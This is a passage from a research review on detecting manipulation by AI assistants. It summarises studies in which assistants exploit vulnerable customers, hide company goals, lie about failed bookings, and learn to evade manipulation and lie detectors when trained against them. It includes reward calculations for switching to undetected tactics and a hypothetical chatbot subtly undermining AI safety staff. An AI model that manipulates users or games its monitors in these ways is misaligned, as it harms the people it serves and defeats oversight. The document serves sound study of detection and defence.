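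Multiplying a strategy's average score by its drop in resistance per point gives an estimate of its total effect. Faked authority had a drop of 0.13 per point but averaged less than 1 point, so its total is at most 0.13. Flattering feedback had a drop of 0.03 per point but averaged more than 3 points, so its total is at least 0.10. On these figures, a company that covered only the most common strategies could leave out much of the effect. The estimates are rough because the drops are correlations between averages and several strategies often appeared in the same dialogue. The drops are also in a language model's resistance, and people may respond differently.

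The main strategies also varied with the setting. Yue and colleagues found the most flattery and encouragement of dependency in emotional support, and more fabrication and faked authority in consumer advice. DeepSeek-V3.2 used more emotional blackmail and less fabrication when the researchers gave it a goal, such as steering the user towards one option. The same kind of instruction barely changed how well users resisted GPT-5.4.

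A short list of techniques may therefore work best for a company that knows its own assistant and customers, while a regulator covering many services would need a longer one. Either list could go out of date if persuaders learn to avoid the techniques on it.

None of these datasets links techniques to harm suffered by real people. To test the reply properly, researchers would need a random sample of conversations from several services, chosen without using a detector, and a measure of harm, perhaps the extra money customers spent compared with similar customers who had talked to a neutral assistant. They could then calculate how much of the total harm involved each technique and how much came from conversations that matched nothing on the list. A short list would be a sound basis for protection if, for example, the same five techniques accounted for 80% of the harm across different services,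 languages and generations of models, but not if the leading techniques kept changing or unlisted ones accounted for much of the harm.

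## Whether manipulation can be seen in the text

A detector for the right technique can still fail if the signs of that technique aren't in the text it reads. How much the text shows depends on whether the detector has to decide if a reply pushes an option, exploits something the customer has disclosed, or serves a hidden goal. In the widow's conversation, the pressing reply clearly pushes the £5 plan. Recognising that it exploits her grief requires knowing that her husband has just died. The conversation doesn't show whether the company told the assistant to keep her paying.

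Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on such questions. In one case, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 when it had no goal. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it wrote "I'd strongly suggest taking the $150 travel voucher" and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason. If it had praised the voucher's flexibility instead, it would have pushed the voucher without exploiting anything. Models also sometimes push an option when they have no goal, so a push alone doesn't show that the airline asked for it.

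### Producing replies with a known cause

To tell whether a goal caused a reply, the researchers first measured what each model would recommend without one. In their method, Goal-Anchored Probing, they asked a model 20 times which of two options it would choose in an everyday decision. They kept the decision for that model only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those agreed. They then made the option the model had chosen less often the company's goal, so they could attribute any rise in recommendations for it to their instruction.

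They wrote 540 decisions in 12 areas, including health, insurance and travel, and tested 15 models. In each message, the customer disclosed distress, money trouble, little knowledge of the subject or having nobody to talk to. A matched message stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The company's instructions came in five versions:

- no goal
- an open goal, which the assistant did not have to hide
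- a goal the assistant had to hide by writing like a neutral adviser
- a goal presented as company policy, approved by management and lawyers
- a goal with 100 points for each success

About 96% of the combinations of model and decision passed the first step, which left 7,745. Each model wrote two replies to every version of the conversation:

7,745 × 4 disclosures × 2 matched messages × 5 instructions × 2 replies = 619,600 replies

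Two language models labelled every reply. Two people also labelled 300 replies, and agreed more about pushing (a kappa of 0.90) than about exploitation (0.69). Where the two people agreed, the models' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time. The researchers trained and tested detectors only on replies that both models had labelled the same way. This made the labels more reliable but probably made the test easier than real use, where a detector must also handle unclear cases.

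### What the assistants did

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed it in 2.1% of replies at most. To find out whether assistants aimed at vulnerable customers in particular, the researchers calculated:

targeting effect = rise in exploitation after the vulnerable statement − rise in exploitation after its opposite

Each rise compares replies written with a goal to replies written without one. The subtraction matters because an assistant can also use the opposite statement, for example by telling a well-off customer that they can easily afford the more expensive option. For the nine open-source models with an open goal, the targeting effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. For lack of knowledge, the effect was −3.4 points, so the assistants made more use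 of customers' claims to know the subject than of admissions that they didn't.

The assistants' tactics varied with what customers disclosed. Assistants most often promised relief to distressed customers and told those short of money that the cost was a saving or an investment. They used flattery and appeals to authority on customers who knew little, and offered lonely customers someone to rely on. One assistant had the goal of keeping a customer with a head injury away from the emergency department. It told the customer that, since they felt so overwhelmed, the best thing was to sleep it off at home.

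Some newer models behaved better. GPT-5.4-mini pushed an open goal in 31% of replies, but it exploited money trouble less than financial security. When the researchers told it to sell a $120 seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy.

### Detecting exploitation

The researchers trained their detectors on the open-source models' replies with an open goal. They then tested them on new decisions, with all four kinds of goal and with six closed-source models whose replies were not in the training data. In the main test, every reply pushed an option and half exploited the disclosure. Giving the best detector the customer's message as well as the reply raised its accuracy from 79% to 83%. The LLM judges averaged at most 62%, slightly worse than a simple program that counted words and word pairs.

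The same word-counting method reached an AUROC of about 85% when it had to pick out exploitative pushes from all replies, including those that pushed nothing, compared with 69% when every reply was a push. This suggests that pushing shows in the vocabulary, while exploitation depends more on how a reply uses what the customer said. The trained detectors relied on more than stock phrases, since their AUROC fell by only 3.2 points when a language model reworded every reply and avoided telltale phrases such as "given your".

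A swap test shows that whether a reply is manipulative can depend on what the customer has said. The researchers kept each reply but replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, and the two labelling models judged the new pair. For example, the reply "With money so tight, lock in today's price" exploits a customer who has just said that money is tight. If the customer has said that money is not an issue, the reply is odd but doesn't use anything they disclosed. The researchers collected 4,226 message-reply pairs in which the swap changed the label. A detector that read only the replies was right 50% of the time, compared with 59% for one that read only the messages and 96% for one that read both.

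A detector that reads only the reply scores 50% by design, because each reply appears twice, once as exploitative and once as not, like "There's no rush" in the widow's two conversations. The 96% is an experimental result, and it shows that a small model can learn how a reply relates to a message.

However, the labelling models labelled only 14% of the swapped pairs as natural, compared with 40% of the originals, so the detector could have succeeded partly by detecting mismatches between message and reply. It was still right on 94% of the natural swaps. Context mattered less in the main test, where including the customer's message raised the detector's accuracy by only 4 points, probably because many replies repeat what the customer has said.

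### Where the detectors transferred

The researchers also tested detectors on instructions and models that were not in their training data. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Does the push exploit the disclosure? | Does a company goal lie behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar models** | | |
| Open goal | 89% | 95% |
| Goal presented as policy | 88% | 96% |
| Points for success | 89% | 98% |
| Hidden goal, neutral adviser | 89% | 61% |
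| Hidden goal, caring friend | 87% | 88% |
| Hidden goal, plain facts | 91% | 48% |
| **New models** | | |
| Open goal | 92% | 94% |
| Goal presented as policy | 92% | 94% |
| Points for success | 91% | 95% |
| Hidden goal, neutral adviser | 90% | 53% |

Exploitation remained detectable under every instruction, even when the assistant was hiding its goal. It was still detectable when the researchers left one of the 12 areas out of training or told the assistant not to repeat personal details. Detection performance fell by 1.4 points when they left out one family of models, and by 6.2 points when customers phrased their disclosures in unfamiliar ways.

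Performance dropped most when the vulnerability was unfamiliar. Detectors trained on three of the disclosures had an AUROC of 73% on the fourth. A control trained on the same number of replies, spread across all four disclosures, reached 84%. Each disclosure attracts different tactics, which may explain the gap. Bereavement was not one of the four, so these detectors might do worse on the widow's conversation than in the headline results.

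### When the company hides its goal

Detecting the goal itself was easy while the assistant pursued it openly. When the assistant had to write like a neutral adviser, AUROC fell from 95% to 61% on familiar models and to 53% on new ones.

Training detectors on a mix of all four kinds of goal raised AUROC for hidden goals on new models from 53% to 84%. Detectors didn't need examples of the exact disguise. After training on open goals, caring friends and plain facts, they reached 82% on the neutral adviser. But the training had to include some hidden goals. On familiar models, a mix without them left AUROC at 60%.

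So the hidden goals did leave traces in the text, but detectors trained only on open goals had not learned to recognise them. It is less clear what those traces were. The replies without a goal came from assistants that had no instructions about tone, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the neutral tone used to hide the goals. They might then wrongly flag an honest company's assistant that had been asked to sound neutral. Adding assistants that have to sound neutral but have no goal could test this.

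A customer may also be able to reduce the effect of a hidden goal by asking a different question. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave travel assistants a sponsorship deal and a choice between a sponsored flight and another at about half the price. Ten open-source models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. An auditor could learn more by asking both ways than from either answer alone, and could treat a large difference between the answers as a sign of hidden influence.

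Jiang and colleagues tested single English replies to invented customers, who each had two options. Real support chats are open-ended and can last many turns, which gives an assistant time to build pressure but also gives a detector more text to read. Every goal in the study went against the model's own preference, so the results don't cover companies whose goals match that preference. Half the replies in the main test were exploitative. In a more natural mix, where 9% of replies were exploitative pushes, about a third of the best detectors' flags were wrong.

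### What a reply leaves out

The pressing reply leaves out the free download, but its wording doesn't show this, so a reader would have to check the company's help pages to notice.

The same difficulty arises with human speakers. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 29,480 short clips from films and from games in which players hide their roles. In 18% of the clips, the speaker gave part of a truthful answer and deliberately withheld something relevant. The researchers' AI system labelled each clip by using the screenplay or the players' secret roles to work out the facts, what the speaker knew and what an honest answer would have included. The researchers note that different situations can produce similar clips, so a clip alone may not show whether the speaker withheld anything.

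LLM judges can miss an omission even when they have the missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges transcripts of medical consultations along with clinical notes, some of which contained a deliberate error. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below a correct version, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the note contained something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

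Changing the wording of the prompt helped little. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones. The omissions were errors that researchers had planted, not attempts to mislead anyone.

The method does suggest a use for narrow detectors. The phone company could list what every customer closing a line should know, such as the loss of the greeting, the free download and the final bill. A detector could then check whether the assistant mentioned each item. Someone would still have to write the list, and a useful reply can't include everything.

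### Patterns across many conversations

Some omissions can't be detected in any single conversation, even by a reader who has all the facts. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Davidson credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the example of an AI system that undermines a group by tactically not saying positive things about it. Davidson imagines a popular chatbot whose goal is to get its developer to train a more powerful successor with few precautions. It could speak a little less warmly about people who work on AI safety than about their opponents. An honest assistant might give any one of these answers, so only the average across many answers would be suspicious.

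Davidson's suggested remedy is to measure the average sentiment of an AI system's statements about different groups. Suppose an auditor finds that 62% of answers about one group are favourable, compared with 55% for another. To judge whether the gap could be luck, the auditor compares it with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. If there are *n* answers about each group and a share *s* of all the answers is favourable, then:

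standard error = √(2*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

Here *s* is 58.5%. With 1,000 answers about each group, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 7-point gap is 3.2 standard errors. If the assistant treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 700 audits. With 50 answers about each group, the standard error is 9.9 points, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly half the time. The auditor would need about 780 answers about each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level.

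These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the auditor asks 50 questions 20 times each and the assistant nearly repeats itself, the 1,000 answers may contain little more information than 50 would. The auditor would also need a stricter significance threshold when comparing many groups. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, and at the 5% level nine or ten of those pairs would show a "significant" gap by luck alone.

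Even a clear gap doesn't prove manipulation. One group may have a better record, or users may ask more hostile questions about the other. The auditor can control for hostile questions by asking identical questions about both groups. A difference in record is harder to account for, because nobody can say what share of answers ought to be favourable. Comparing the system with an earlier version or with other developers' models would at least show whether its gap is unusual.

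Finding a strong preference takes far fewer answers. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes an AI auditor that asks a model short questions such as "Name something you like", each in a new conversation. After 15 to 20 answers, the auditor looks for anything that comes up much more often than chance would predict. If a model named the same brand in 8 of 20 answers, that would stand out, but a difference between 62% and 55% would not.

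A customer can't run either kind of test on other people's conversations, although a platform or regulator might be able to. A chatbot that targets only some users could also defeat both tests. If it held back praise only from staff at AI companies, the affected answers might number 50 among millions and would barely change the overall average.

### Persuasion by many claims

A persuader may not need any of the techniques on a typical list of manipulation techniques. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions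 by 10.6 points, 27% more than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values worked less well than the plain instruction.

Training models to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive. In the method that worked, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would most persuade the listener, and the persuader sent that one. This resembles the attack the sceptics worried about, in which every message looks ordinary and the manipulation lies in choosing which one to send.

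The facts prompt and the training both led models to make more checkable claims, and both tended to make those claims less accurate. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. With the facts prompt, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. In conversations with that combination, the AI made about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, across all conversations.

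The inaccuracy probably came from making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that in the later contests with expert debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Facts can be persuasive even when an AI isn't told to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that, in conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to change people's minds. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced it by 3.8 points. A technique detector would be right to flag nothing in the factual conversations if the facts were true and fairly chosen, but it can't check whether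 they were.

### When fact-checking helps

People are not good at telling from conversation alone whether an AI adviser is reliable. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with AI assistants, some of which always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

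An automated fact-checker can supply some of the missing feedback. In the 2025 study, one model picked out the checkable claims, and another searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100. The scores correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). If a conversation has 22 claims and 30% are inaccurate, such a system has six or seven errors it could catch, even if the tone is calm and a technique detector finds nothing.

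Checking more claims also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fact-checker wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, and its errors were independent, it would reject at least one claim in 68% of conversations that contained 22 true claims. A reviewer should therefore look at the share of claims rejected, not at a single rejection.

Removing false claims can weaken misleading persuasion without weakening honest persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. When it argued in favour, 23% of its main factual claims were clearly false, and belief rose by 11.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims fell to 6% and the rise in belief to 4.6 points. Its ability to argue people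 out of conspiracy theories hardly changed. But almost all of the theories were false, so mostly accurate claims can still lead people to a false belief.

Fact-checkers may also find fewer false claims as models improve. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* repeated part of the 2025 study with a newer OpenAI model, the same facts prompt and 60 of the issues on which people were easier to persuade. The model moved opinions by 12.6 points, and 96% of its claims passed the fact-check. Every claim passed in three-quarters of the conversations that contained checkable claims.

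The prompt also told the model to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Showing participants the model's instructions before the conversation cut the effect by half, to 6.3 points. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI made no difference. The participants reacted to the chatbot's purpose. A fact-checker doesn't examine that purpose, and Jiang and colleagues' detectors often missed it when the assistant was hiding it.

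## What happens when the persuader adapts

A detector's test results measure how well it identifies manipulation in the test messages. A persuader that adapts to the detector will send different messages, and how different they are depends on how much it can learn about the detector.

In the mildest kind of adaptation, someone asks the persuader to be subtle without telling it anything about the detector. A persuader that can see which of its messages the detector flags can go further and choose the methods that get through. In the strongest kind, developers include the detector's score in the reward, so training changes the persuader itself. This can happen unintentionally if a company deletes every conversation that a detector flagged and then trains its assistant on the successful sales that remain, because this also trains the assistant to avoid flags.

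### Asking for subtlety

Modzelewski and colleagues built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages, to find out whether AI persuasion is harder to detect than human persuasion. They began with persuasive texts by people: news articles in all six languages, and posts by diplomats and Reddit arguments in English. Four language models then produced four versions of each text:

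- a paraphrase, with the same level of persuasion
- a rewrite that made the persuasion subtler and harder to detect
- a rewrite that made the persuasion stronger
- a new text, written freely from a neutral one-sentence summary

The same four models then acted as LLM judges, without any training for the task. In each test, they had to separate about 500 persuasive texts from about 500 neutral ones written by people. For the English texts, these are the average changes in F1 compared with the human originals:

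| Version | Relative change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −1% |
| Subtle rewrite | −20% |
| Stronger rewrite | +5% |
| Free writing | +10% |

The pattern was the same in the other five languages. By default, AI persuasion was easier to detect than human persuasion, and it became harder to detect only when someone asked the AI to be subtle.

The drop varied widely between judges. On English news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.40. The neutral texts never changed, so the judge made the same number of false alarms each time, and the scores imply that its recall fell from around two-thirds to less than a third. On the Reddit arguments, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 fell only 6%. But its F1 on the human originals was 0.667, which is what a program would score by flagging every text. A judge that flags nearly everything would go on flagging most persuasive texts as they became subtler,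 so its F1 would fall little.

These judges were not narrow detectors, and a detector trained on subtle rewrites might do better. The rewrites had a recognisable style. They used "might" more often than the human originals, and relied more on plain statements than on exclamations or rhetorical questions. But careful, honest writers also write this way, so a detector that relied on these features could flag them too.

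It is also unclear whether the subtle texts still persuade people, because Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether readers changed their minds. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts and agreed that about 98% met the criteria for persuasion, but a text met them if it used any of six broad strategies, such as oversimplifying a problem or calling on the reader to act. If the subtle versions lost much of their persuasive force along with the wording that made them easier to detect, the judges' failure to catch them would matter less.

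### Choosing what gets through

A persuader that can check its drafts against the detector doesn't need to understand how the detector works. If a guilt detector catches 85% of guilt trips, and the persuader writes ten and sends one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup> = 80%

The detector's recall against this persuader is therefore about 20%, rather than 85%. This assumes that the detector's misses are independent. If ten drafts use the same idea, the detector may catch them all, and the persuader then has to try something else. The calculation also assumes that the persuader has unlimited access to the detector or a good copy of it. If customers run the detector as a browser extension, any company might get this access by installing it.

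*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which concerns lies. People and a language model rewrote statements up to ten times and saw a lie classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. The language model got 91% of false statements past the classifier, compared with 53% for people.

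Results from the opposite task suggest that the language model may have evaded detection without learning from feedback. When the aim was to make true statements look false, people succeeded 52% of the time and the model only 4%. A model that was learning from the scores should have succeeded at both tasks. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that it made generic changes that the classifier associates with truth. The classifier may simply be more likely to label text as true when a language model wrote it.

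### Putting the detector in the reward

Developers can train a persuader against a detector by rewarding it for persuading people and subtracting a penalty for each flag:

average reward = persuasion − *λ* × chance of a flag

Here *λ* is the size of the penalty, measured in the same units as persuasion. The formula is the same whether a developer wants an honest assistant or a company wants to get past a regulator's detector. In both cases, training favours anything that persuades people without being flagged, and honest argument is only one way to do that.

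Suppose the phone company's assistant can answer bereaved customers in three ways. An honest reply persuades 20 in 100 to keep the line for £5 a month. A reply that uses guilt persuades 50, and one that uses social pressure, such as the line about regretful widows, persuades 40. The penalty is 60, and the detectors wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. The assistant's rewards depend on which techniques the detectors cover:

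| Reply | Customers persuaded per 100 | Chance of a flag, both covered | Reward | Chance of a flag, only guilt covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 5% | 17 | 5% | 17 |
| Guilt | 50 | 85% | −1 | 85% | −1 |
| Social pressure | 40 | 55% | 7 | 5% | 37 |

When the detectors cover both guilt and social pressure, the honest reply gets the highest reward, so training should make the assistant honest. When they cover only guilt, social pressure gets more than twice the reward of honesty, so training should lead the assistant to use social pressure.

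In general, honesty pays best only if this holds for every technique that persuades better than an honest reply:

*λ* > extra persuasion / extra chance of a flag

Guilt persuades 30 more customers than honesty and is 80 percentage points more likely to be flagged, so the penalty must exceed 30 / 0.8, or 37.5, to deter it. When a detector covers social pressure, the penalty for that tactic must exceed 20 / 0.5, or 40. With a penalty of only 20, the assistant would use guilt despite the flags. But if the detectors flag social pressure no more often than honest replies, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Raising the penalty could even do harm, because training might remove whatever triggers false alarms on honest replies, such as ordinary sympathy.

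Average recall does not show this difference. On a test set with equal numbers of both techniques, the detector that covers only guilt has an average recall of 45%. A detector that catches 45% of each technique has the same average, but with that detector, a penalty above 75 would make the assistant honest. If the first detector caught every use of guilt, its average recall would rise to 52.5%, but the assistant would behave the same way.

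Recall measured before the assistant adapts is also a poor guide to recall afterward. If the assistant originally used guilt in nine out of ten manipulative replies, the detector that covers only guilt would have caught 77% of all its manipulative replies. After the assistant switched to social pressure, the detector would catch 5%. It would also flag 5% of an honest assistant's replies, so the company couldn't use the flag rate to tell whether its assistant had become honest or had switched to a tactic the detector doesn't cover.

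The example assumes that training finds the most rewarding reply. Real training may not find it, and whether that helps or hurts depends on where the model starts and which replies it happens to generate during training.

### A courtroom experiment

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this reward. Small language models played the prosecutor in London criminal trials from between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a sceptical juror, who started with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt and gave a new estimate after each of three speeches.

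The researchers first rewarded the prosecutors only for raising the juror's belief. After 100 training steps, the smaller of the two main models raised it by 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. In one theft case, it told the juror about invented surveillance video from a pub. The juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which probably made inventing evidence unusually effective.

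The researchers then added a detector. An LLM judge checked each trial for 11 forbidden strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one it used, the same amount it gained by raising the juror's belief by 30 points. The penalty reduced the number of forbidden strategies used by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its starting point. The reductions were largest when the researchers first fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 simulated trials in which a stronger model had used no forbidden strategy. Simply telling the prosecutors which strategies were forbidden had no lasting effect. They sometimes acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning just before breaking them in their speeches.

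The penalty reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than it reduced distortion, such as inventing evidence. This may be because the models often failed to recognise their own inventions as false. However, when Wei and colleagues trained the models without a penalty to recognise inventions almost perfectly, the number of forbidden strategies they used hardly changed.

These results are encouraging for detectors, but they may overstate how honest the prosecutors became. The same judge supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so part of the drop could be strategies it no longer recognised. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them, but only some of those trials came from prosecutors trained with the penalty. The penalty also left a gap, because the list of acceptable strategies included time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear.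 A prosecutor could switch from a forbidden strategy to guilt without being penalised, and a count of forbidden strategies would not show the switch.

### Training on user feedback

A persuader can also learn to manipulate, and then to manipulate less visibly, even when its developers only want to satisfy users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed and the user did not see the error.

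When every user rewarded harmful behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged people to give in to temptation, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others rewarded good advice. To please both groups, the chatbot had to tell them apart, and it learned to do so from their background descriptions, even when just 2% of users were susceptible. It encouraged the susceptible users and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

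Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using LLM judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tested several versions of the judge, including one with a general prompt, one with a set of written principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user gave up on the trip, the failed booking no longer mattered. As in the phone company example, the assistant switched to a technique the filter did not cover, although most versions of the filter only withheld reward rather than punishing anything. The judges also found the new behaviour harder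 to recognise.

A filter can fail even when it recognises the behaviour that developers are worried about. The judges could recognise the therapy chatbot's harmful replies and removed many of them from training, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones, and the filtering experiments used a small model from 2024. More capable models might be better at finding subtle substitutes, but they might also be more consistently honest from the start.

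### Training against lie detectors

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on when training against a detector produces honesty. The study, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, used 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer a question truthfully or contradict information it had been given. For instance, an executive might ask about a rumoured problem with the company's app, and the assistant could admit that the app had shown unsuitable content to children or deny that anything had happened.

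The researchers simulated human raters who preferred lies unless a lie detector exposed them. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so a model would score highest by always lying without being caught. Three conditions determined whether the models learned to do that.

When the model could try out its own answers during training, it lied in more than 85% of answers if the detector's recall was below about 70%, but became mostly honest if recall was high enough. One model trained against a detector with 95% recall lied in 8% of its answers.

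Some training methods let a model write several answers and reinforce the ones that score best. Others teach it from a fixed set of better and worse answers. When trained on fixed answers, the model lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught a realistic share of lies, probably because it could not try out different lies to see which ones worked.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from the version they started with, which in this case was fairly honest. At a recall of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and with a very weak one, all the answers followed the same odd template.

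The first condition shows how much the model gained from choosing its lies. If *r* is the detector's recall, then a lie picked at random earns on average:

2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*

Lying scores more on average than the 1 point for a truthful answer only if the detector's recall, *r*, is below a third. Yet lying became the dominant behavior at recalls of up to about 70%. The models must have been finding kinds of lies that the detector missed much more often than average.

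In one case, many of a trained model's lies still scored well above truthful answers but just below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors in training only when recall is above 90%, and keeping another monitor out of training to check for evasion.

Manipulation detectors would struggle to meet that standard. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies that the open-source models gave vulnerable customers. In Srivastav and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 missed 12% when given the right category. But the 90% figure comes from one dataset and one set of rewards, so the safe level for manipulation detectors could be higher or lower.

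Lying and manipulation are alike in that either can be rewarded more than honesty if it goes undetected, and a model allowed to experiment may find what the detector misses. The detector was also more like a text classifier than it may seem. It used the internal activity of the original model as that model processed each answer, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its words.

The main difference is that a lie in this study contradicted a known fact, so the labels weren't in dispute. Much manipulation consists of true statements, like most of the pressing reply to the widow. A lie reworded to get past the detector was still a lie and earned 2 points however clumsy it sounded, whereas a guilt trip reworded until it no longer sounds like one may not make anyone feel guilty. The study is good evidence that training can find gaps in a detector, but it doesn't show how persuasive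 a manipulator would remain after learning to exploit them.

### Lessons from adversarial inputs

Computer vision researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. Many have built detectors for adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. They have generally found that a detector can look effective against a fixed set of attacks and then fail once the attacker targets the detector's score.

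Training a detector on attacks aimed at it helps only partly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector this way on three image datasets. It outperformed several standard detectors, but 51% to 58% of attacks that resembled its training attacks got past it. When the attacker limited the changes to the image in a different way, about 95% got past it on two datasets and 38% on the third.

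Those percentages don't apply to manipulation, because the attackers could use the detector's internal calculations to adjust each pixel, while a persuader has to write sentences that make sense and still influence someone. But in both cases, a detector's success against earlier attacks is little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a conversational persuader against a manipulation detector over several rounds, retraining the detector each time. Wei and colleagues trained persuaders against a judge that never changed. Kirchner and colleagues used several rounds, but for school mathematics.

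Davidson argues that repeated training would push a persuader towards honesty. Tian and Rizoiu came closest to testing this, with simulated social media accounts trained against a detector. The accounts and the detector received the same number of updates, so neither could win by practising more. Training stopped after a set number of rounds, or earlier if both sides' rewards and the detector's miss rate had settled. But the accounts learned when and how to post, not how to word a message, so Davidson's argument remains untested for conversation.

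One result suggests that retraining would help a detector recover, at least at first. When assistants hid a company's goal behind the tone of a neutral adviser, Jiang and colleagues' detectors could still recognise exploitation but did little better than chance at telling whether a company's goal was behind the persuasion. After training on such replies, they detected the hidden goal with an AUROC of 95.5%. They also reached 94% on assistants that hid the goal by acting like a caring friend, and 93% on those that gave only plain facts. So a detector that has learned one disguise may recognise others. However, the assistants followed fixed instructions and had no chance to adapt to the retrained detectors.

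### What evasion costs the persuader

Defenders can reply that a detector is worthwhile if it makes a persuader less effective, even if the persuader still manipulates people. If guilt works better than any tactic the detectors miss, a persuader that gives it up will persuade fewer people. In the phone company example, switching from guilt to social pressure cuts the number of customers persuaded from 50 to 40 in 100. An honest reply would have persuaded 20, so an incomplete set of detectors still removes a third of the gain from manipulation.

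Jiang and colleagues provide partial evidence for this. When they told the open-source models to hide the company's goal, the share of replies that pushed it fell from 54.1% to 26.2%. The same models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal, so the extra pushing caused by the goal fell from 40.2 percentage points to 12.3. Each extra hidden push would have to work more than three times as well as an open one to make up the difference.

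Advice that seems neutral might work better, since people may resist it less. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did, so the effect on actual sales is unknown. The assistants were also trying to look neutral to a customer and got no feedback from a detector. A persuader trained against a detector might find a way to push more often without being flagged.

The benefit also varied by type of customer. When the open-source models had to hide the goal, their extra exploitation of distressed customers almost disappeared, but for customers short of money it barely changed, from 10.4 to 10.2 percentage points. One reply looked like a balanced comparison of costs but ended by suggesting a financing plan that would commit a customer with little money to the company's preferred option.

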